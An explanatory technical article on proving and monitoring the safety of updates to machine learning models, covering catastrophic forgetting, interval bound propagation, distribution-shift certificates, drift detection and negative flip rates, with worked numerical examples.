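# Provably safe updates to machine learning models in safety-critical use

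## What a model update is and what a proof about one can say

Provably safe model updating is the study of how to change a machine learning model already in use while keeping a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour. Such models steer cars, read medical scans or decide whether a file is malware, so a wrong output can injure someone or let an attack through. Their makers test them before release, but have to change them when the conditions of use change or somebody finds a kind of input on which the model fails. The earlier test results then describe only the old version. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that computing costs, deadlines or lost access to the data often make it impossible to repeat every test. Researchers are therefore interested in what they can establish about a new version by proof, or by a limited amount of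 fresh testing.

### Parameters and updates

Most of these models are neural networks. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a scan, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible diagnosis. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes this function as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. In symbols, layer i computes zᵢ = σ(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where zᵢ₋₁ is the output of the previous layer, Wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ holds the biases, and σ is the non-linear function.

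The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, usually written θ. Training adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network small enough to work by hand has two parameters and computes

output = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x).

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the input x = 1 gives 2, x = 3 gives 6, and every negative input gives 0. Networks used in practice are built from the same parts but have millions or billions of parameters.

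An update adds a change u to the model's parameters θ, so that θ' = θ + u. This notation, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use, covers full retraining, fine-tuning (a shorter round of further training on new data) and patching, because it does not specify which data or algorithm produced u. Below, "update" also covers changes to a network's architecture or to the format of its numbers, such as when a maker compresses a model to fit a smaller chip.

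Makers update models for two main reasons. One is distribution shift, or drift, which is a difference between the data a model was built or checked on and the data it now receives. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists the usual causes in hospitals: changes in scanners, imaging protocols, patients, disease prevalence and clinical definitions. The effect can be large. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are big collections of chest X-rays from different hospitals, labelled for the same 14 findings. *CARL-CXR* (2026) reports that models trained on one collection lose 5 to 15 AUROC points on the other, depending on the finding. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients with a finding above patients without it; 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect.

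The other reason to update a model is a vulnerability, meaning a newly found kind of input, natural or made by an attacker, on which the model fails. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes a search for such inputs in a self-driving system. A program called AdvSim took recorded traffic scenes and altered the movements of nearby vehicles in a simulator to cause as much trouble as possible. Collisions rose by 376%. Retraining on the original data plus the new scenes reduced them, but only to 17.7% of cases. Ordinary repairs typically help in this way without showing which failures remain.

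Both reasons often apply at once. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, consider a car that encounters scenes outside the set of inputs for which engineers had verified its network. The engineers widen the set and fine-tune the network, so the old proof covers neither the added inputs nor the changed parameters.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Even a small update with a harmless purpose can change outputs it was not meant to change, because all inputs share the same parameters. Suppose the two-weight network should output 2.2 at x = 1 instead of 2. Raising w₂ from 2 to 2.2 fixes this, but it also moves the output at x = 3 from 6 to 6.6, although nobody had found a fault there. Training on the new example alone measures only the error at x = 1, so it does not reveal the side effect. If 6 was right, the update has caused a regression, which is something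 the old version did correctly and the new version does not.

Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses much of an earlier ability in this way. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a language model with two million parameters on four tasks involving three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition. Under standard training, the model's accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed completely with each new one. The effect also occurs in clinical models. *Stable-Drift* (Theofilou, Thota and colleagues, 2025) studied it in classifiers of COVID-19 lung scans that had to adapt from one hospital's images to another's.

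*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) attributes forgetting to shared parameters and claims that new updates "inevitably" overwrite or distort what supported the old behaviour. That claim is too strong, because sharing parameters makes interference possible, but whether it happens depends on the training. The small language model just described kept all its tasks when its training data included examples of the earlier ones.

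How far a model's weights move during an update only partly predicts how much the model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and the network sometimes forgot even when its weights had hardly moved. The change in its output probabilities on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between old and new, explained 96%. In large language models, the corresponding figure fell to 71%. A maker can monitor this divergence during training for signs of forgetting, but a correlation of this kind cannot certify any particular update. For networks that outline organs in gynaecological images, *What to Preserve, Where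 to Adapt* (2026) likewise finds that the location of a change within the network matters as well as its strength.

An update with a harmless purpose can still make a model worse. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained two versions of a nine-billion-parameter language model, one on 579 worked solutions to mathematics problems about eight times each and the other on 4,480 solutions once each. Both solved about 95% of a set of held-out problems. Sheikh then trained both on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The version trained on 4,480 solutions still scored about 95%, but the one trained on 579 fell to 86.0%. The two had scored about the same before the update, so a model's good test result is weak evidence about how an update will affect it.

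Engineers have two standard defences. The first is a penalty on parameter change. In elastic weight consolidation, a widely used form, training minimises

new-task error + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ(θ'ᵢ − θᵢ)²,

where Fᵢ estimates how much parameter i mattered to the old task and λ sets the overall strength. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated earlier tests of this method on permuted and rotated images of digits. It reduced forgetting clearly and slowed new learning slightly. But the penalty is only a price. If moving an important parameter lowers the new-task error by enough, training will move it, and nothing in the formula caps the damage to the old task.

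The second defence is replay, which mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data. Replay rescued the small language model, and Theofilou and colleagues found that replaying well-chosen patient scans substantially reduced forgetting across hospitals. Its success varies with the update. When Sheikh replayed 6.25% of the original mathematics solutions during later training, this prevented the loss in a gentle round of training and removed 89% and 46% of it in two harsher rounds. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that good retention on a fixed sequence of benchmark tasks does not show that a model has kept its calibration, or its sensitivity in particular groups of patients, under real clinical drift. Both defences make a good update more likely, but neither supplies a statement about the updated model that a maker could rely on without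 checking it.

### Two kinds of guarantee

A proof about a model update begins with a requirement, or specification, which is a precise claim about the model's behaviour that we can prove, refute or test. There are two kinds of guarantee, which serve different needs.

A guarantee of the first kind covers every input in a stated set. Cheng and Yan write it as

for all x in D_in, f(x) is in D_out,

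where D_in is the set of inputs under study and D_out the set of safe outputs. For an image classifier, D_in might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and D_out every output that ranks the right label first. There are no exceptions inside the set, however rare or contrived, which is why this kind suits inputs chosen by an attacker. Outside the set it is silent. The sets that people can write down tend to be simple ones, like small changes to a known picture, and "every street scene with a pedestrian in it" is not among them.

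A guarantee of the second kind concerns an average over a population, such as the error rate over all the patients whom a clinic will see. Nobody can examine the whole population, so one tests a random sample and allows for bad luck in the draw. Hoeffding's inequality says how much to allow. If each of N independent cases scores 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error, then with confidence 1 − β

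true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

With 10,000 fresh cases and 99% confidence, β is 0.01. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605; dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00023, and the square root of that is 0.0152. With 99% confidence, then, the true error is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the observed one. If a model errs on 200 of the 10,000 cases, its observed error is 2%, and its maker can state with 99% confidence that its true error is at most about 3.5%. With 1,000 cases, the allowance would be 4.8 points. Because of the square root, reducing the allowance to a tenth takes a hundred times as many cases.

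The 99% describes the procedure. At most one such sample in a hundred will be so favorable by chance that the stated limit is false. The inequality holds however the model works, and a billion-parameter network requires no more cases than a tiny one. The cases must be independent random draws from the population in question, and they must be "fresh", meaning that they played no part in training the update or in choosing it over others. Drift violates the first condition. Dietterich stresses that such guarantees hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the sample, and that if actual use concentrates on a region the sample covers poorly, the error there can be arbitrarily large.

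A model with an average error rate of 2% can still fail on every patient in a small group. An update can also introduce errors on cases that the old version got right without changing the overall error rate (these errors are called negative flips and are covered in "Comparing the new version with the old one case by case"). Very rare harms are impractical to measure by testing alone because they require so much of it. Dietterich gives one death in 10⁸ hours as an acceptable risk for an automated lorry on a motorway. If deaths occurred at a constant rate, confirming that figure with 99% confidence by driving alone would take about 460 million hours without a death.

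A limit on a probability can itself be certain, so whether a result involves probability does not determine which of the two kinds it is. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) compute limits on the probability of an unsafe output that hold with certainty, because they start from a formula for the distribution of inputs and sample nothing. For a network from a well-known aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one. It remains uncertain whether the formula describes the inputs that the network will receive in use.

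### Sound and complete checking

A guarantee over every input in a set requires more than a search for failures, because a search can miss some. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They used a standard attack algorithm to search for a slight alteration to an image of a handwritten eight that would make a network misclassify it. After 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, the network still classified the worst image found as an eight. An exhaustive search within the same limits on the alteration then found an image that the network classified as a two.

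A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a requirement over the whole set. It may return one of three answers, "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the requirement holds whenever the verifier answers "holds". They call it complete if it never answers "unknown", and answers "violated" only when a violation exists. Safety depends on soundness. With a sound but incomplete verifier, a maker may have to hold back a good update because the verifier can't prove it meets the requirement, but will not release a bad one because of a false proof. A program that always answers "unknown" is also sound, so a sound verifier's practical value depends on how often it answers "holds" when the requirement does hold.

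Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, note that complete (exact) verification of ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem, so in practice the worst-case running time increases very rapidly as the network grows. They also caution that the proofs usually called "sound" concern a network computed with exact real numbers, whereas a device rounds its numbers. The section "Checking that the deployed model is the one that was proved" covers this gap.

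### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of the sound methods in common use, and several later methods build on it. It gives each quantity in the network a lower and an upper limit, computing these layer by layer from input to output. Gowal and colleagues applied it to uncertain inputs with fixed weights. In that case, a layer turns an interval with midpoint μ and half-width r into one with midpoint Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| is the table of weights without their minus signs. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both limits gives the new limits. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

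For updates, the uncertain quantities are the weights. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to networks in which each weight can lie anywhere in its own interval. Layers then multiply one interval by another, and the smallest and largest products are always among the four found by multiplying an end point of one interval by an end point of the other.

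The two-weight network illustrates every step. Suppose the input is fixed at x = 1, the present weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and the output must be at least 1.5. An update may change each weight by up to 10%, so w₁ can lie anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and w₂ anywhere in [1.8, 2.2].

1. The product w₁ · x lies in [0.9, 1.1].
2. Both limits are positive, so ReLU leaves them as they are.
3. Multiplying by w₂ gives the four corner products 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, 1.1 × 1.8 = 1.98 and 1.1 × 2.2 = 2.42.

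The output lies in [1.62, 2.42]. Since 1.62 exceeds 1.5, the requirement holds for every pair of weights in the two intervals. A few multiplications are enough to prove this, even though there are infinitely many pairs. The result holds regardless of the data or training method that produced the new weights. "Computing in advance which updates are safe" calls a set of parameter values with this property a safe region. The requirement also holds if the input x can take any value in [0.95, 1.05], because the first product then lies in [0.855, 1.155] and the output in [1.539, 2.541].

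Here the limits are exact because each uncertain quantity appears in the calculation only once. When a quantity appears twice, interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as if they could vary independently. *SIRA* (2025), which applies interval arithmetic to the design of neural network hardware, calls this the dependency problem. Suppose a network computes h = ReLU(w₁ · x) as before, sends h along two paths, and subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic subtracts [0.9, 1.1] from [0.9, 1.1] and returns [−0.2, 0.2]. If the output must be at least −0.1, the verifier has to return "unknown", although the requirement holds.

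Splitting the interval helps because the same subtraction gives [−0.1, 0.1] for h in [0.9, 1.0] and again for h in [1.0, 1.1], so the requirement holds on the whole interval. Repeating this step wherever the limits are inconclusive is called branch and bound, and Boetius and colleagues explain how it can turn an incomplete method into a complete one. However, the number of boxes to check can grow quickly. Halving the range of each of 20 weights produces more than a million.

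Depth makes matters worse because the looseness accumulates from layer to layer, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge of their own use of the method, and because the true range also widens. In a chain of ten layers with one positive weight each, letting each weight change by up to 10% allows the output to fall to 0.35 times its original value or rise to 2.59 times. Wicker and colleagues still obtained useful limits for networks with millions of weights in a few minutes. Gowal and colleagues got further with fixed weights by training networks specifically to have tight intervals. But on small versions of varied ImageNet photographs, with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, 93.87% of the test images still lacked a proof of correct classification.

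## Stating the requirement and seeing what drift or a new weakness does to it

A maker should write the requirement down before changing the model. Otherwise it is tempting to define the requirement as whatever the new version does well. Dietterich outlines how safety engineers arrive at requirements, using the example of an automated lorry on a motorway. They define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the lorry is supposed to work. Then they go through scenarios, such as a car cutting in from the left, and list the possible harms with the severity and probability of each. They decide how much risk is acceptable and divide the resulting requirement among the lorry's subsystems, so that a neural network in one of them has a precise requirement to meet.

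### Four forms of requirement

A set requirement is the claim from the previous section that f(x) is in D_out for all x in D_in. Cheng and Yan tested their methods on a one-tenth-scale car whose network turns a camera image into a point to steer towards. For that network, D_in would be a set of camera images and D_out the points inside the lane.

An average requirement limits the expected loss on a population:

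E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)] ≤ δ.

Here P is the population of cases, y is the right answer for input x, ℓ is a loss that measures how bad the output is, and E_P is the average over P. If the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, δ = 0.03 means a chest X-ray model may be wrong on at most 3% of a hospital's patients. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state their requirements this way, usually with the error rate as the loss, and require the limit to hold no matter what new data the update uses.

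A difference requirement compares the new version f' with the old version f:

for all x in D_in, |f'(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

A company that compresses the model in an insulin pump to fit a cheaper chip might require that the recommended dose never change by more than 0.1 units.

A forbidden-action requirement applies to controllers:

for all s in S, π(s) is not in F(s).

The controller π picks an action in each state s, S is a list of states, and F(s) contains the actions forbidden in s. For the lorry, one line of the list might forbid accelerating whenever a pedestrian is less than ten metres ahead. In mathematical terms this is a set requirement with a separate D_out for every state. In practice it is easier to write, because a safety engineer can go through the list line by line without knowing anything about the network. (SafeAdapt, a method covered in "Computing in advance which updates are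 safe", works from labels of this kind.)

### Requirements that cover every input in a set

Drift cannot make a proved set requirement false, because the proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. The previous section proved that the two-weight network outputs at least 1.5 for every x in [0.95, 1.05], and this remains true even if drift moves all the inputs to 0.95. But the proof doesn't cover inputs outside that range. If drift moves them to 0.6, the unchanged network outputs 1.2, which is too low.

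A maker can at least detect this when D_in is a simple shape, such as a range for each quantity, because a program can then check during use whether an input lies inside it. Cheng and Yan assume the car has such a monitor. "Re-verifying the updated model by reusing the earlier proof" explains how engineers then extend the proof to a larger set.

A sound proof covers every input in D_in, so if a new weakness is found in a verified model, either the failing input lies outside D_in, D_out permits a harmful output, or the model on the device differs from the one in the proof. The remedy depends on the cause. Retraining on the failing input is the usual first response, but it does not correct a D_out that permits harmful outputs.

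A proved difference requirement also holds when inputs drift within the set it covers, but it preserves the old version's faults as well as its merits. If the pump's patients change and the old doses become wrong for them, the new doses will be within 0.1 units of those wrong doses. The requirement can be checked without true labels, which may be months away. A maker can run both versions on today's inputs and count how often they differ by more than ε. Agreement on those inputs is evidence that the update changed little, but not that either version is right.

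For a forbidden-action requirement, drift changes how often the listed states occur, which does not affect the proof. But the proof does not cover states that nobody listed. A vulnerability in a verified controller will typically be one of these, and the engineers respond by adding it to the list. The controller also acts on the state its sensors report, which may be wrong. If fog causes the perception network to report an empty road, the controller can accelerate towards a pedestrian without breaking the rule as written. If the rule is proved only for the controller, the perception network needs its own requirement.

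### How far an average can move

An average requirement is much more fragile, because a test result carries over to a changed population only if something limits the change.

The simplest such limit takes three lines to derive. Let p(z) be the share of cases of kind z in the old population and q(z) the share in the new one, where z includes both the input and the right answer. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss changes by

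Σ (q(z) − p(z)) · ℓ(z).

Kinds of case that have become rarer contribute zero or less, so leaving them out can only increase the sum. For the remaining kinds, ℓ(z) is at most 1. The increase is therefore at most the sum of q(z) − p(z) over the kinds that have become more common. This sum is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). It is the share of the old population that one would have to replace to obtain the new one. So

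new average loss ≤ old average loss + TV(P, Q).

With an error rate of 3% and a distance of 0.04, the new error rate is at most 7%. If the 3% was measured on 10,000 test cases, the sampling allowance from the previous section raises this bound by 1.5 percentage points.

The same bound shows how a vulnerability affects an average error rate. Suppose a malware filter errs on 3% of files, and someone discovers a new trick for disguising malware. The 3% figure remains correct until attackers use the trick. Once disguised files make up 4% of traffic, the population has changed by at most 0.04. If the filter misses all of them, its error rate becomes 0.96 × 3% + 4% = 6.88%, just under the bound of 7%. Attackers control the share of disguised files, so a bound based on last month's traffic offers little protection.

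The total variation distance often reaches its maximum of 1 for changes that hardly matter. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) points out that this happens whenever the old and new data do not overlap. A new scanner that leaves a faint pattern on every image is enough, even if no doctor could tell the images apart. The bound on the error rate is then 103%, which rules nothing out. The distance is also hard to estimate from samples. No two scans are identical, so counting how often each image occurs would give a distance of 1 even between two samples from the same hospital.

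A change in the relation between inputs and their correct labels is harder to detect, because it can happen without any visible change in the inputs, and the labels may arrive months later. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* that unlabelled data cannot reveal such a change, so they have to assume that it does not occur. This is a strong assumption in medicine, where a virus can mutate or a vaccine can alter the symptoms, changing what the same findings indicate.

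### Certified accuracy under a limited shift

Most recent certificates replace total variation with the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the average gap between cases in the old population and their matches in the new one, under the matching that makes that average smallest. Adding a faint pattern to every scan is a small shift under this measure.

Gokavarapu and colleagues prove the most direct bound of this type:

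new average loss ≤ old average loss + ρ · L.

The inputs shift by at most ρ in Wasserstein distance, and L (a Lipschitz constant) limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes. With an old loss of 0.03, ρ = 0.01 and L = 4, the new loss is at most 0.07. The bound requires a loss that changes gradually, so it does not apply directly to a plain count of errors. A sound verifier can supply L, which makes the whole certificate computable. However, Kumar and colleagues note that L becomes extremely large for deep networks. With L = 100 in this example, the loss limit would be 1.03, which is too high to rule anything out.

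Kumar and colleagues avoid L by changing the model. Before classifying an image, their system alters it at random, for instance by scaling its red, green and blue channels by random amounts. Two similar images then produce overlapping ranges of altered images. The total variation bound applies to this overlap, and here the distance is known exactly because the engineers chose the random noise. If two images are a distance d apart, the chance of a correct answer differs between them by at most some ψ(d). Averaging over all matched pairs, and choosing a ψ that is concave (its slope never increases), gives

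|old accuracy − new accuracy| ≤ ψ(ε)

for every shift of Wasserstein distance at most ε. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the standard error function. Take σ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, which corresponds to brightening one colour channel by about 7% in the average image. Accuracy can then fall by at most 5 percentage points.

The experiments used a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. One type of noise, which picks a single colour channel at random, gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. The certificates also cover attackers, who may alter some images more than others as long as the average size of their alterations stays within ε.

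These are real guarantees on networks of a useful size, but they cover only changes that keep the right label the same and that somebody has written down in advance as a transformation. Kumar and colleagues leave changes such as weather to future work. A new scanner or patient population is at least as hard as weather to express as a formula. The guarantee also applies only to the randomised model, so a maker who wants it has to deploy that model and accept any loss of accuracy the noise causes.

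Later work has done more to improve the mathematics than to remove this obstacle. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the single constant L with a curve showing how much the loss can rise when a data point moves a given distance. The smallest concave curve above it limits the worst-case loss. This limit is tighter than the one from L and applies even to losses with no finite L. But the distance needed to cover the gap between a sample and its population shrinks only like N^(−1/n), where N is the number of cases and n is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving that distance takes about a thousand times as many cases, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

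Other certificates measure shift differently. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses the average and variance of the loss to bound the worst-case loss for shifts within a given Hellinger distance. The method treats the model as a black box, so it can be applied to large models, but the Hellinger distance also reaches its maximum when old and new data do not overlap. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) considers a model moving to a new group of users, each with their own data, as when a product spreads to other hospitals. It bounds how the error rate will vary across the new users, and the bounds held in tests on CIFAR-10.

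Guarding against a larger shift also makes the model less useful. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) studies classifiers that return a set of labels meant to contain the right one with a stated frequency. The experiments set the thresholds on 1,000 clean photographs and tested them on 49,000 blurred or otherwise corrupted ones. Without any adjustment for shift, the guarantee failed throughout. Methods that allow for a shift did better, but their sets grew steeply as the allowance increased, and a set of 200 labels may satisfy the guarantee but be useless in practice.

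Whether a guarantee can be restored after a shift depends on what has changed. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines systems that answer only when they are confident enough and pass the other cases on. In one of its data sets, requests that the system was not built to handle make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test data. If only that proportion had changed, the total variation distance between the two would be 0.119. When such requests rose to 30%, the share of the system's answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old test cases to match the new proportions restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. A change in the right answers themselves was harder to correct. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with fresh labels restored the share to 91.3% by roughly halving the number of requests answered, and at 10% the recalibrated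 system answered none.

### Noticing drift in time to act

All these certificates take the size of the shift as given, but a maker rarely knows it. The alternative is to monitor the model in use and raise an alarm when its performance drops. Repeating an ordinary statistical test produces too many false alarms. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run every week on new data, has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in two years.

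Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this for the case where labels eventually arrive. Before release, they compute an upper limit U on the model's error rate from labelled test cases. During use, they keep a lower limit L_t on its average error rate over the first t cases, and raise an alarm when

L_t > U + ε_tol,

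where ε_tol is the increase that the maker is willing to tolerate. What distinguishes L_t from an ordinary confidence limit is that, with high probability, it is correct at every t at once. A maker can therefore check after every case, for as long as the model is in use, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen δ. This holds even if the population drifts gradually, as long as the cases are independent and the loss has a fixed maximum. Labels can come late, which only postpones the alarm.

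This test ignores changes that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of digits and then gave it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that consistently triggered the alarm, although it is probably the mildest to a human eye. A monitor that looked for any change in the images could not have ranked the distortions by harm.

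The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that a real increase in error is detected quickly. In their simulations, 1,000 test cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points in U. With an observed error rate of 3% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would then sound only when L_t passed 10.5%. Averaging over the model's whole history causes further delay. If a model has served 10,000 cases at 3% error and its error rate jumps to 20%, the running average needs another 4,167 cases to reach 8%. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, but they occur on average at least 1/δ steps apart. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay varies inversely with the increase in loss, so the most harmful shifts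 trigger an alarm soonest.

Labels are often scarce as well as late. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model guess the labels of most cases and use a few true labels to correct for its mistakes:

estimated loss = average loss with guessed labels + (average true loss − average guessed loss on the labelled cases).

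A good second model makes this estimate less noisy, but even a poor one leaves it correct on average, so the limit on false alarms holds whatever the model's quality. In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, each time step brought one labelled and fifteen unlabelled cases. The true loss crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor using only the true labels raised one at about step 800, and a monitor using no labels never raised one. About 2,560 cases therefore passed through the model between that crossing and the first alarm. The test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital, and a stricter false-alarm limit would delay the alarm further.

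Without labels, a guarantee has to rest on an assumption. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, and raise an alarm when the share of flagged cases rises. The predictions can be crude. In tests on housing, bicycle hire, credit and health data, they explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, yet usually at least three quarters of the flagged cases did have large errors. False alarms stay within the stated limit only if wrongly flagged cases do not become more common after release. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this condition in realistic settings, but a particular hospital would need labels to confirm that it holds there.

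The least demanding monitors use only the model's own outputs. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four classifiers that judge whether a message to a language model is harmful. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In 86.8% of 800 runs covering five types of shift, it raised an alarm after the shift and no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With the 100-score window, the average detection delay was 39.7 messages.

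Those results somewhat overstate how well the method works. The new messages were mostly harmful and replaced harmless ones all at once, so the monitor had a large change to detect. Nobody measured whether the classifiers had become less accurate. False alarms occurred on 2% to 9.5% of ordinary streams, depending on the classifier. For one classifier, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless traffic came from a mixture of sources, as it would in practice. In a simulation where only some of the messages changed, the monitor needed 20% of them to change before it could detect the change reliably. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% and took about 930 messages to detect the change.

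Output monitors can also miss vulnerabilities. Leong took 22 attacks that had made one classifier score harmful messages as safe and fed them to the monitor on that classifier, which missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A successful attack of this type makes the scores look normal, so the monitor has little to detect. Even when there is a signal, a monitor may detect it late. The monitor in *Available Guardrails* caught a 2.5% change in the right answers within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time. So for harms that are serious the first time they occur, a monitor can shorten the exposure but cannot replace a requirement that holds beforehand. "Accepting updates on test data, once and in sequence" returns to drift in the tests that decide whether to approve an update.

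### When the requirement itself is wrong

Everything above assumes that the requirement describes what people want, but it can leave something out. Dietterich gives the example of a self-driving car that must stay at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car records a gap of more than two metres and no violation, although it would have come too close if the pedestrian had stood still. An update could be proved to satisfy the two-metre rule and still make such events more common. Dietterich proposes counting these counterfactual near misses, but that requires a causal model of what the pedestrian would otherwise have done, which is far harder to specify than a distance.

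A requirement can also rule out a needed fix. Suppose doctors revise the definition of a finding, and the revision changes the right answer for 5% of old scans. A model that perfectly follows the new definition scores 95% on the old labels. If the requirement is at least 97% on those labels, the correct model fails, while one that still follows the old definition passes.

Difference requirements are especially likely to conflict with repairs. A requirement that no output between x = 0 and x = 3 change by more than 0.1 rules out the earlier repair of the two-weight network at x = 1. Exempting the inputs from 0.9 to 1.1 doesn't resolve the conflict. For positive inputs, this network's output is proportional to x, so no choice of the two weights corrects the output at x = 1 without also changing it at x = 3. The engineers have to enlarge the network or allow a bigger change elsewhere, and they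 can make that choice openly only if both requirements are written down.

Meeting the old requirement also doesn't ensure that an update fixes a new weakness. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that their definition of a safe update places no condition on the new task, and that leaving the model unchanged always satisfies it if the model already met the requirement. A maker responding to a vulnerability therefore needs a second requirement that states which outputs the model must now give for which inputs, alongside the one that protects what already worked.

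## Comparing the new version with the old one case by case

To find out whether an update has preserved what already worked, a maker can run both versions on the same labelled cases and compare their answers one by one. Comparing the two averages is not enough. Suppose the old model gets 9,000 of 10,000 cases right and the new one gets 9,200 right. Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, yet the cases may divide like this:

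| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 8,600 | 400 |
| **Old version wrong** | 600 | 400 |

The update corrected 600 errors (positive flips) and introduced 400 new ones (negative flips). The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two, so accuracy would also have risen by 2 points if the update had corrected 200 errors and introduced none, or corrected 1,000 and introduced 800.

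The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that flip from right to wrong:

NFR = (1/N) · (number of cases with f(x) = y and f'(x) ≠ y).

Here the rate is 400/10,000, or 4%. Some papers, including *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), instead divide by the number of cases the old model got right. That gives the same update a rate of 4.4%, so published rates are not always comparable.

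The rate also depends on how accurate the models are, because a model that makes few errors can't have many negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides the observed rate by the rate expected if the two versions made their errors independently. In the example, the expected rate is 90% × 8% = 7.2%, so the relative rate is 56%.

Correcting 600 errors sometimes outweighs introducing 400 new ones, but not always, because people and other software adapt to a model's known errors. A radiologist who has learned to double-check one type of scan will not be looking for mistakes on another type that the old version always read correctly.

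### How common negative flips are

Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate and measured it on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared two copies of ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the test photographs, but they differed on 10.4% of them. Replacing one with the other would therefore cause about 5.2% negative flips and no gain in accuracy. Many negative flips thus come from chance in training and are unrelated to the purpose of the update. Large improvements don't eliminate them. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 produced a rate of about 3%.

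Adding new classes makes the problem worse. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, trained an 18-layer network on half of the ImageNet classes and then a new one on all of them. The old network was right and the new one wrong on 9.15% of the test photographs from the original classes.

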